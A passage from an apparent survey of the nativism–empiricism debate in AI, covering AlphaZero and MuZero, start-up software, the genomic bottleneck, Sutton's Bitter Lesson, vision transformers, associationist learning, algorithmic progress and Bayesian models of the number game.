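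Marcus had a stronger argument about breadth. He pointed out that each trained copy of the program could play only one game, on a board of one size, whereas a person who knows Go can play on a larger board or try to lose on purpose. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes AlphaZero as a form of general *tabula rasa* learning, "albeit limited to three games", and notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

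He also conceded that people are surely not born with the rules of Go, and that they probably learn to search through moves, using their concepts of time, cause and intention. This weakens AlphaZero as evidence for his list, because the program's most valuable innate component, its tree search, is one he thought people lack at birth. AlphaZero shows that structure suited to a task helps with that task, but it gives little evidence about whether a general intelligence needs an innate concept of an object.

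### MuZero and the missing rules

Marcus thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it really took the human knowledge out, and he called this observation indisputable. DeepMind soon removed a large part of that knowledge. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which had to play the same games without being given the rules.

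AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to determine which moves were legal, what position followed each move and when the game had ended. MuZero's search uses a learned world model with three parts. The first turns the board or the screen into a list of numbers. The second takes a list and a possible move, and produces a new list and a predicted reward. The third uses any list to predict which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The designers trained all three together to make these predictions accurate. The numbers did not have to describe the board, as long as they were useful for planning.

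MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. It also played 57 Atari games and beat the previous best program at 42 of them. Marcus had predicted that a system for both board games and video games would need broader innate machinery than the earlier programs for either kind of game. MuZero played both with less innate knowledge than AlphaZero had.

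MuZero still used search and a convolutional network. It had access to the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the positions it simulated. For chess, its designers gave it the last 100 positions instead of the eight AlphaZero used, so that it could predict draws correctly, a choice that required knowing the rules of chess.

Schrittwieser and colleagues then tested what the search contributed. They trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that estimates the value of each action without search. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search during play mattered less in the Atari games, where MuZero did well even with a single simulation, probably because training had already built most of the benefit of search into the network. In Go, more search time kept making it stronger.

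In Marcus's notation, MuZero learned from experience (*e*) most of the knowledge that had been built in (*k*), while its algorithms (*a*) stayed almost the same. A designer could reasonably conclude that a good general procedure is worth building in, and that a learner with enough practice can pick up the facts of a particular game. This is closer to LeCun's position than to Marcus's, although MuZero practiced on a very large number of games, whereas a child learns the rules of chess in an afternoon.

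### Start-up software

The gap in practice is central to the best-known proposal for giving machines what children have, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017). The paper argues that AI systems need "start-up software", the abilities that children have long before they take up a new game or alphabet. It concentrates on intuitive physics, which leads a learner to expect objects to persist, be solid and move along continuous paths, and intuitive psychology, which leads it to expect other agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently. The paper also calls for machines that build causal models of the world, combine old concepts into new ones, and get better at learning with each task.

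Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's 2015 network practised for about 924 hours and scored less than 10 per cent of what a professional player scored after about two hours of practice. Improved versions later reached 83 and 96 per cent of the professional's score. But after two hours of play, one of them still scored below 3.5 per cent, while pressing buttons at random scores about 1.5 per cent. Two of the paper's authors watched expert play for two minutes and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

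Lake and colleagues thought start-up software could explain this. Someone who watches an expert avoid the birds will guess that birds are dangerous, without dying from one. People can also change their goal at once, for instance to get the lowest score or to beat a friend by only a little. The network would need retraining for each new goal.

A reviewer objected that comparing the human players with the network was unfair, because the players had years of experience and the network had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines should not have to either. They took no position on whether people's starting abilities are innate or learned in infancy. Their argument therefore supports prior knowledge of any origin, whether it comes from pretraining on a large body of data or from a hand-built physics module.

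Learning to play video games also required less start-up software than the Frostbite example suggested. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, beat the human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It had no built-in physics or psychology, but it learned a model of each game and planned with it, which supports the proposal's other claim, that learners should build models.

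### What an innate concept would be

In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, the philosophers Laurence and Margolis (2024) defend rationalism about concepts, their term for what this report calls nativism. To make the dispute more precise, they ask what is in a learner's "acquisition base", meaning everything psychological that the learner uses to acquire other things but did not learn. Rationalists include abstract representations and learning mechanisms each dedicated to one subject, such as space or number, while empiricists leave both out.

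A nativist therefore need not believe in any innate concepts. If children are born with a mechanism that learns only about space, their spatial concepts are learned, but the explanation is still rationalist. Similarly, an engineer could give a machine a learning mechanism that deals only with objects instead of writing in a concept of an object, an option that Marcus's list obscures. Alnica Visser's review of the book, *Stephen Laurence & Eric Margolis, The Building Blocks of Thought* (2026), reports the worry that this definition makes it much too easy to be a rationalist, though she thinks it is well motivated.

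Laurence and Margolis support their view with seven arguments, which draw on the abilities of infants and animals, similarities between cultures, and the ease with which people learn some things, among other evidence. One argument is that a learner sometimes needs an initial grasp of a subject to learn more about it. In *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) give the example of possibility, asking how a learner who can represent only what is the case could come to think about what might have been. Language models complicate this argument because they answer questions about what might have happened, though nobody gave them a concept of possibility beforehand. But they learned from vastly more language than a child hears, so they don't settle how a child does it.

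Spelke, herself a nativist, thinks that too many innate concepts would make learning harder, because the learner would have too many combinations to consider. Margolis and Laurence reply that adults have far more concepts than infants and still learn well. They add that a learner with only sensory concepts could also try out wrong combinations forever. They think further innate structure helps by limiting which combinations the learner tries.

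### What fits in a genome

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) uses biology to argue for innate structure, beginning with animals that can do things almost as soon as they are born. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs the kind its biological parents do. Because the foster mother digs a different kind of burrow, this experiment separates inheritance from upbringing better than most.

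Innate structure has an evolutionary advantage. A species that functions at 98 per cent of its adult ability from birth will lose fewer of its young than one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. Learning is useful when the world changes too quickly for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local trees are.

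Zador then asks how genes could specify a brain, and his answer rests on a short calculation:

- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
- To say which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
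- A complete list of connections would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Including the strength of each connection would increase this total. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections takes about 60,000 bits, and its genome has room for thousands of such lists. Its wiring is in fact nearly the same from one worm to the next.

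A human genome cannot list every connection in the brain, so Zador concludes that it must contain rules for growing the wiring. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a brain of any size. Much of the cortex may consist of copies of one standard circuit, and the areas for sight and hearing have similar wiring. Convolution is also a compact wiring rule, inspired partly by knowledge of the visual cortex. Zador calls this limit on the genome a "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be useful, because short rules are more likely to be general.

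The calculation rules out an innate wiring list, but it doesn't show that people inherit only a little. A hundredth of the genome could hold about as much information as a dozen novels, which is plenty of room for Marcus's ten elements. The calculation also doesn't show that the compact rules are about objects or causes. One of Zador's examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. That is an instruction to learn, and an empiricist could say the same of most of the genome's instructions for the cortex. The evidence against this reading comes from what newborn animals can do, but Zador acknowledges that humans, who spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, are an outlier.

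### Whether evolution is learning

An empiricist can accept all of this and reply that evolution is itself a kind of learning. On this view, the colt's ability to walk came from its ancestors' experience, and an engineer can get the same result by training a network for longer.

Marcus calls the claim that evolution is a form of learning one of the weakest replies he has heard. He argues that if any change over time counts as learning, then rock formations are a product of learning too, and the word no longer distinguishes Locke's empiricism from Plato's nativism. Evolution produces machinery that already contains knowledge, and that knowledge is innate to the individual animal wherever it came from.

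Zador describes animals as the product of two nested loops, a slow one in which evolution adjusts the genome and a fast one in which each animal learns during its life. Training a neural network does the work of both, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". If so, it is unfair to compare the millions of examples a network needs with the few a child needs, because the child's total leaves out what its ancestors' lives contributed.

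Zador also argues that the learning loop can change each connection directly, whereas the evolutionary loop can change connections only through the genome, so whatever evolution passes on has to be compact. Engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually copy all or most of its connections, without having to compress them.

Marcus's remaining objection is that it may be downright foolish to make each AI system repeat a large part of a billion years of evolution when designers could build in the results. He accepts that biologists don't know exactly what those results are, and that nobody has systematically searched for the innate knowledge that would help across many kinds of problem. Zador thinks training could run much faster than natural evolution, which needed the lives of quadrillions of animals. If he is right, designers may not have to know what evolution produced, because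 a network with enough data could learn it.

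## The case for general learning from large amounts of data

Empiricists in AI think that a general learner with enough data can acquire most of what nativists want to build in. They point to the history of the field, in which programs that learned or searched on a large scale repeatedly overtook programs that contained their designers' knowledge.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The essay draws on four cases. In chess, most researchers tried to use the special structure of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, except that the successful programs also learned by playing against themselves.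 In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks later replaced these programs.

Sutton saw the same sequence each time:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
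3. Progress later levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses much more computation, through search and learning.

Sutton thought general methods win ultimately because the price of computation keeps falling. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. But programs with built-in human knowledge can use the cheaper computation too, so the argument also requires that they benefit less from it. If built-in knowledge gave a tenfold advantage at every scale, there would be no reason to leave it out. Sutton argued that they do benefit less, because human knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale up.

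Sutton's conclusion is narrower than is often assumed. He wanted designers to build in "meta-methods", general procedures for discovering things, rather than start from a blank slate. He granted that built-in knowledge helps for a while, which may be enough for someone with a deadline. His argument is also neutral between neural networks and symbols, since he supported search as well as learning. Search was the main tool of symbolic AI, and the 1997 chess program used little learning. The essay does not imply that people lack innate concepts, but Sutton did oppose building space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries into machines, which rules out much of Marcus's list.

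Four cases are a small sample, and Sutton chose them. He also set no date for "the long run", so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the breakthrough hasn't come yet. In all four subjects, practice or data became easy to get in large amounts. A chess program can practice by playing against itself, but a robot learning to handle plates needs new ones when it breaks them.

### What convolution saves

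Convolutional networks are a good test of Sutton's extra premise because we can count what their designers built in. For example, two layers of an image network might each be a grid of 32 by 32 units, or 1,024 units per layer.

| How the layers connect | Weights | Assumption about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit to every unit | 1,048,576 | None |
| Each unit to a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, with its own weights | About 9,000 | Nearby points matter most |
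| Each unit to a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, with the same weights everywhere | 9 | A pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in every place |

The last row is convolution, and its nine weights are called a filter. Suppose the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The weighted sum is 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and 0 over a patch of even brightness. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, and the network applies it across the whole picture.

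A fully connected layer can do everything this filter does, because training could set its million weights to copy the filter at every position. But the network would have to learn to detect edges separately at each position, from pictures with edges there. A convolutional network can use an edge in one corner to improve its detector everywhere. With few pictures, the million weights would also fit accidental features of those pictures. Convolution therefore reduces the number of examples needed, which should matter less as examples become plentiful.

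See (2018) reports a debate in which LeCun called built-in structure a "necessary evil", while the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning called it a "necessary good" that lets systems learn more from less data. LeCun claimed that a network similar to a convolutional network, but without its built-in constraints, would work just as well after longer training. He guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years.

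### Vision transformers

Two years later, researchers at Google ran an experiment close to the one LeCun had described. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares and fed these to the network in a row, like the words of a sentence. From the first layer on, the network could combine information from any two squares. It had a list of numbers for each position in the row, but before training, these lists contained no information about the picture's layout, such as the fact that square 15 lies directly below square 1.

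Researchers trained networks on datasets of three sizes, then tested how often each network correctly named the object in pictures from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 categories.

| Training pictures | Transformer with 86 million weights | Transformer with 307 million weights | Against convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | Far behind |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | About level |
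| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | Ahead |

In *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale* (Houlsby and Weissenborn, 2020), the best convolutional network trained on the smallest collection of pictures scored 85.8 per cent. Of the networks trained on the largest collection, a large transformer scored 88.6 per cent and a leading convolutional network 87.5 per cent, and the transformer used about a quarter as much computation.

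The datasets in these comparisons differ in kind as well as size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained models on random samples of the largest one. A transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million. Sutton's argument depends on this pattern, in which the advantage of built-in knowledge shrinks with scale and then reverses.

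The network also learned some of the knowledge that its designers had left out. After training, the lists of numbers for squares in the same row or column resembled each other, so the network had recovered the grid. Giving it the grid in advance did not help. In a quick test with five labelled examples per category, the version with the grid scored 64.0 per cent and the version without it scored 64.2. Some parts of the early layers also attended mainly to nearby squares, much as a convolution does. The focus on nearby squares that is built into convolution evidently suits pictures, but with enough data it did not have to be built in.

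Vision transformers now need far less data to compete. In *ViT-5* (2026), one trained only on the 1.3 million pictures reached 86.0 per cent, against 85.5 for the best convolutional network of similar size and cost in the paper's comparison. Better training methods made much of the difference, and some of these brought structure back indirectly. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes an influential method that trained a transformer partly to imitate a convolutional network. Designers also commonly train on cropped and mirrored copies of each picture, which teaches a network that these changes leave the object the same. Modern training improved convolutional networks too, and the two designs now score about the same on large collections. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that convolution still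 helps when there is little data.

### One way of learning for many subjects

The empiricist claim extends beyond vision to learning in general. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *The New Associationism* (2026) that language models, image generators and game-playing programs all depend on supervised learning, in which training corrects a system's guesses by comparing them with right answers. He thinks the great achievement of recent AI was to find ways of getting these answers without a teacher, so the method is not limited to tasks where people supply them.

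The correct answers for training a language model are easy to get, because the network guesses a missing word and the original text contains it. For an image generator, designers add random noise to a picture and train the network to guess the noise, which they know because they added it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears.

Game-playing is harder, because the only feedback is a win or a loss many moves later. One solution is temporal-difference learning, in which the program estimates its chance of winning at every position and uses each estimate to correct the one before. If it puts its chances at 50 per cent now and 60 per cent a move later, it raises the first estimate a little towards 60. The final result corrects the last estimate, and over many games the effect spreads back to the estimates for the opening positions.

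Rothschild connects this to associationism, the old doctrine that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food when they heard a signal. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that such expectations change in proportion to the error. In a simplified form, their rule is:

change in V = α(λ − V)

Here *V* is the strength of the expectation, *λ* is the outcome and *α* is the learning rate. If a dog expects food with strength 0.6, food arrives (*λ* = 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, the expectation rises by 0.04 to 0.64. The next time food arrives, the expectation rises by less because the food is less surprising. Neural networks also learn by making small corrections in response to error, though a large network spreads each correction over billions of weights in many layers.

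Two features of this picture favour the associationists. The learning rule stays the same from one subject to the next, whereas a Bayesian model, which weighs hypotheses against the evidence, needs a new set of hypotheses for each subject. The rule has also turned out to be powerful. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why such networks would never explain structured thinking. Rothschild thinks nobody can plausibly say so now. He adds that AI has undermined an argument, dating back to Plato, that knowledge must be innate because there is no workable account of learning.

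Rothschild limits his conclusion in several ways. He asks only what would follow if AI systems were good models of human learning, and leaves it to psychology and neuroscience to find out whether they are. He separates training from use, since a trained language model working through a problem does something much more like reasoning than conditioning. He also points out that the learning rule works inside designs, such as convolution and attention, that no associationist imagined. (He goes too far in saying that networks can feasibly learn to see only with structure like convolution's, since vision transformers manage without it.)

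Rothschild's last limit matters most for the argument with nativists. A learner can use the same learning rule for every subject and still start with biases specific to number, space or other minds. Rothschild thinks the success of AI does not affect the evidence for such biases in children. If he is right, that success removes an argument for nativism but does not show that nativism is false.

### Variety of experience

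The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues, in *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, that larger and richer experience changes how a system generalizes, beyond simply letting it memorize more examples. He relies on experiments that varied the experience and kept other things fixed.

In one study, Felix Hill, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues taught networks to follow instructions and then tested them on new combinations of familiar words. They varied only the setting, keeping the words and the split between training and test the same. Networks that learned by acting in a simulated three-dimensional world got all the new combinations right. Those that learned from still images or by acting in a two-dimensional world did much less well.

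Another experiment, by Raventós, Paul and colleagues, trained networks to predict the next point on an unknown line after seeing a few others. Suppose a network has trained only on lines through zero with slopes 2 and 5, and the new points are (1, 3) and (2, 6). The right prediction at 3 is 9, but a network that has memorized its two lines will use the nearer one and predict about 6. Networks trained on few lines behaved like this, as though no other lines existed. As the number and variety of training lines increased, the networks changed quite abruptly to a general solution that also worked on new lines.

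Variety had a similar effect in language. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a model's training text. The model still learned something about it from related constructions, and it learned more when those appeared with a wider range of words. Lampinen's group also found that agents handled new patterns of cause and effect better if their training included more varied ones.

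Lampinen argues that small artificial tasks can mislead psychologists. A researcher who thinks the mind works by logic will tend to design a task structured like a logic problem, and a logical model will then do well on it. He also says he has seen little evidence from controlled experiments that a body or a physical setting improves language models on language-only tests, so richer experience does not help with everything.

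In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that networks train on orders of magnitude more data than people do, and concluded that designers should build in much more innate structure. The experiments compare networks with each other, so they don't answer this objection. But they do weaken the assumption that a network's failure on a small task shows a permanent limit, since it may succeed after more varied training.

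### What designers still choose

Nativists can reply, as Marcus did about AlphaZero, that people design every network. Designers chose the transformer's attention mechanism, its size and its training task. In 2019 Sutton counted vision as a victory for general methods, although he acknowledged that the winning networks still used convolution, which builds in knowledge about pictures.

Empiricists can answer that design choices matter here only if they are specific to one subject. Vision transformers have very little built in that is specific to images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues say they added knowledge of two-dimensional layout by hand only when cutting the picture into squares and when adjusting for pictures of a different size. The rest of the design came from work on text. LeCun made a related point in his debate with Manning, describing convolution and similar devices as a substrate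 that training needs to work at all. None of these design choices gives a network innate concepts of objects or causes.

Human knowledge also enters these systems through the data. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and the 303 million pictures came with labels from 18,000 categories. A system that learns from such data has few built-in concepts, but it did not discover everything by itself. Sutton has made this criticism, and many of the people who cite his essay disagree with him about it.

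### Whether nature uses supervised learning

In a podcast interview in September 2025, Sutton said that supervised learning obviously does not happen in animals ("Squirrels don't go to school"). He held that language models gain a great deal of human knowledge from human text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In his view, language models, the most successful general learners, may themselves repeat the mistake he described in "The Bitter Lesson".

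Rothschild agrees that animals are not given labelled examples in nature, but he thinks they may make their own. Some neuroscientists believe that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, in which case the input that follows serves as the correct answer. There is also evidence that the chemical messenger dopamine tracks the difference between expected and actual reward, much as temporal-difference learning, a method largely developed by Sutton, would predict. The theory of constant prediction remains controversial, and Rothschild calls the evidence only suggestive.

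LeCun and Sutton disagree about where feedback should come from. LeCun wanted systems to predict "everything from everything" without labels, while Sutton wants them to learn from the consequences of their actions. Neither proposal requires innate concepts, so the disagreement offers little support for nativism. It does mean that the success of language models is weaker evidence for Sutton's programme than for the broader claim that data can replace built-in structure.

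### Algorithms and computation

Sutton wrote that in the long run the only thing that matters is making use of computation. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, seems to give more credit to better methods. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

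Some of his evidence concerns reinforcement learning, which follows a first stage of training on predicting text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three successive Claude models predicted text almost equally well after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Kaplan's statement is compatible with Sutton's, because Sutton was contrasting general methods with human knowledge of a particular subject, and a better way to learn from rewards is a general method. Many algorithmic improvements also help only at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design for text that it replaced. At 10¹⁵ operations, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much computation to match the transformer, and at 10¹⁷ about 28 times,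 so someone working with small computers would have seen much less reason to switch.

Finding better algorithms also takes computation, because researchers have to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computation)^0.45. In this model, doubling the computation for experiments while research labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37 per cent. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

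Sutton's explanation is weaker than his advice. He named the falling price of computation as the ultimate reason for the pattern, but if that price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that better algorithms bring a roughly threefold to fourfold gain each year. Cheaper hardware cannot account for that gain, so ideas about how to learn must matter a great deal.

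A nativist could still ask how general those ideas are. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to grade the answers, and people who know programming or mathematics design many of the tasks. If much of the recent gain came from that work, human knowledge of particular subjects is still entering the systems, through their training tasks rather than their architecture.

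## The case for shared principles of intelligence

Nativists and empiricists disagree about how much should be built into a learner from the start. Some researchers begin instead with the problems that every learner faces. A child, a mouse and a robot all have to draw conclusions from too little evidence, make decisions in limited time and learn from their mistakes. If these problems have best solutions, minds and machines that solve them well should share some principles. On this view, AI researchers should study those principles directly. The claim is at Marr's computational level, so it leaves open whether a solution uses symbols or network weights.

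Cognitive scientists have no agreed definition of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who helped convene a working group on the subject in 2026, says in the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) that her field thinks of intelligence as much broader than solving tasks. The case for shared principles therefore rests on particular problems, the best known of which is a guessing game.

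### Rational inference in the number game

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum described the number game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999). A hidden computer program accepts some whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few of the accepted numbers and guesses which others the program accepts.

Eight people played. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers a fairly similar chance of being accepted, with 8 a little ahead of 9, and 17 ahead of 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the program accepted only powers of two, although those numbers also fit other rules, such as being even. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they expected it to accept numbers close to those four.

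Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, explains their choice. A learner who follows it multiplies the plausibility of each hypothesis beforehand (its prior) by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true (its likelihood). Tenenbaum assumed that the examples come at random from the numbers the program accepts. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, so a program for even numbers would produce any particular one with probability 1/50. There are only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so the probability for that program is 1/6. For four examples:

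- "Even numbers" has a likelihood of (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000.
- "Powers of two" has a likelihood of (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296.
- The ratio between them is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800.

In other words, it would be a strange coincidence if a program that accepts every even number happened to produce four powers of two.

The prior can still change which hypothesis is more probable. Suppose a player thinks "even numbers" is 20 times as likely as "powers of two" before seeing any examples, because it is more familiar.

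| Examples | Verdict if both start equal | Verdict if "even numbers" starts 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Powers of two, 8.3 to 1 | Even numbers, 2.4 to 1 |
| 16, 8 | Powers of two, 69 to 1 | Powers of two, 3.5 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | Powers of two, 4,800 to 1 | Powers of two, 240 to 1 |

After one example, the two players disagree, and after four, they would both bet heavily on powers of two. But every learner needs a prior, a bias towards some rules over others. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only the four numbers shown, while "powers of two" covers six, so the examples are about five times as probable under the first rule, since (6/4)⁴ is about 5. People don't consider that rule because it is so odd, but a learner with no preferences would have to favour it.

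To judge a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include it. In the Gureckis Lab's online demonstration, *Bayesian Number Game*, five rules that include 4 have these probabilities after the single example 16: powers of four (0.33), powers of two (0.16), squares (0.10), multiples of four (0.04) and even numbers (0.02). These add up to 0.65, and narrow ranges such as "4 to 17" bring the total to 0.67. The total for 2 is only 0.19. After four examples, one rule has nearly all the probability, so the model gives each new number a probability close to 0 or 1.

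Tenenbaum's model contained 5,083 rules and ranges, and its predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. A version that ignored the size of each rule accounted for 74 per cent, and one that always chose the narrowest rule accounted for 47 per cent. The model produced both rule-following and similarity-based behaviour from one principle, whereas many psychologists thought that people have a separate mental system for each.

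Eight people are a small sample, and the Bayesian model did less well on a collection of answers to 255 sets of examples. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, found a correlation of 0.66 between its predictions and people's answers. Given 66 and 78, it put the probability of "multiples of 6" at 0.53 and "even numbers" at 0.05, but people mostly missed the multiples of 6. A neural network trained first to copy the Bayesian model and then on people's answers reached 0.81. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), AI agents searched for better models of the same answers, and one of the successful models gives each example less weight than Bayes's rule does. If each example counted half as much, 16, 8, 2 and 64 would favour powers of two by 69 to 1 instead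 of 4,800 to 1.

### Thinking with limited time

A computer can easily check 5,083 rules, but most everyday questions have endless possible answers. A principle for real minds therefore has to account for the time and effort that thinking takes. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their version resource-rational analysis. They look for the way of thinking that best balances good decisions against that time and effort.

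The best balance between accuracy and effort can involve little thought. Suppose that, given everything a commuter knows, there is a 70 per cent chance that the northern route will be faster today, but the commuter can use this knowledge only by imagining typical mornings and noting which route wins each time. A random guess would be right 50 per cent of the time. Imagining one morning and choosing the winner is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Imagining three mornings and choosing the more frequent winner is right 61 per cent of the time, and imagining any number of mornings can never do better than 70 per cent. The first imagined morning therefore adds eight percentage points, and the next two together add about three. If imagining takes effort, it makes sense to stop early.

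This kind of theory predicts particular mistakes. People's conclusions depend on the order in which they see examples, although under Bayes's rule the order should not matter, because the likelihoods multiply to the same product. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people saw seven numbers one at a time. Those who began with 30, 31 and 33 decided the rule was "numbers around 30", and kept to this when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. Those who saw 31 near the end had already decided on "multiples of three", and ignored the 31. People who had to remember three other numbers at the same time stuck even more firmly to their first idea.

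Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a model that considers only a few hypotheses at once. It works like this:

1. A language model proposes hypotheses, each consisting of an English description and a short computer program.
2. The system runs the programs to see which ones fit the examples, and gives shorter descriptions a higher prior.
3. When a new example arrives, the language model revises some of the hypotheses. The system then weighs them again and drops the weakest.

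With 70 hypotheses, the model reproduced the effects of order, and with 20 it behaved like the distracted players. The team also tested it on 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. An earlier model searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example, while the new one considered five and matched people's accuracy much better. In a game where players discover a hidden rule by building arrangements of coloured shapes, more computation eventually made the model less like people.

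These results are good evidence that people consider only a few hypotheses at a time. They are weaker evidence that people choose the best number to consider, because the researchers set that number rather than deriving it from the effort that thinking takes. The language model had also learned from human writing, so it would tend to propose the kind of hypothesis that people think of. The step-by-step procedure made some difference, though, since the same model matched people less well when it processed all the examples at once.

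### Learning from prediction error

Rescorla and Wagner's rule, which changes an expectation in proportion to the error, agrees with Bayes's rule in simple cases, though the two look quite different. Suppose that four bus journeys took 20 minutes on average and the fifth takes 30. The new average is 22 minutes. A learner can also reach 22 by adding a fifth of the 10-minute error to the old estimate.

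If the true journey time is steady, the learning rate should fall with experience, from a fifth to a sixth and so on. If the bus company keeps changing the route, old journeys become less relevant and the rate should stay high. Rescorla and Wagner left the learning rate for the experimenter to choose, but an analysis based on rational inference can explain what it should be.

Errors can also help a learner decide what to learn from. Dupoux and colleagues cite evidence that infants prefer to look at sequences of intermediate complexity, neither too predictable nor too confusing. Similarly, some game-playing programs replay the experiences they predicted worst, and others receive a reward for reaching situations they predict badly, which makes them explore.

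A network trained only to predict can also learn useful information that nobody labelled. Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, trained a network on internet video to predict any patch of a scene from other patches. They then altered the input to move one patch and checked which other patches moved in the prediction. Patches that moved together usually belonged to the same object, so the team could pick out objects without training the network on object labels. But empiricists also rely on learning from prediction, so this result is no reason to prefer shared principles to their view.

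### Growing up and scaling up

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) uses these ideas to contrast two routes to intelligent machines. "Growing up" starts, as he thinks animals do, with the ability to model the world, predict the effects of actions and choose among them. Language comes later and makes these abilities far more powerful. "Scaling up" starts with a simple mechanism for finding patterns in data and relies on more data and computing power to produce everything else. He points out that a mouse can handle objects in new situations without language or a huge amount of training data, and with a brain about a thousandth the size of ours.

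Tenenbaum thinks scaling up is worth trying, "at least if you have a trillion dollars", but he also thinks it explains why language models are so uneven in ability. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a very hard American mathematics contest for high school students, but less than 75 per cent on one for eight- to ten-year-olds. Models have improved greatly in the year since, so this example is weak evidence of what scaling can't do.

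He proposes to keep language models but use them mainly as translators. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) describes an approach called "rational meaning construction", in which a language model turns sentences into a probabilistic program, where the reasoning happens. The program makes random choices, so running it many times produces a range of possible situations, with the likelier ones appearing more often.

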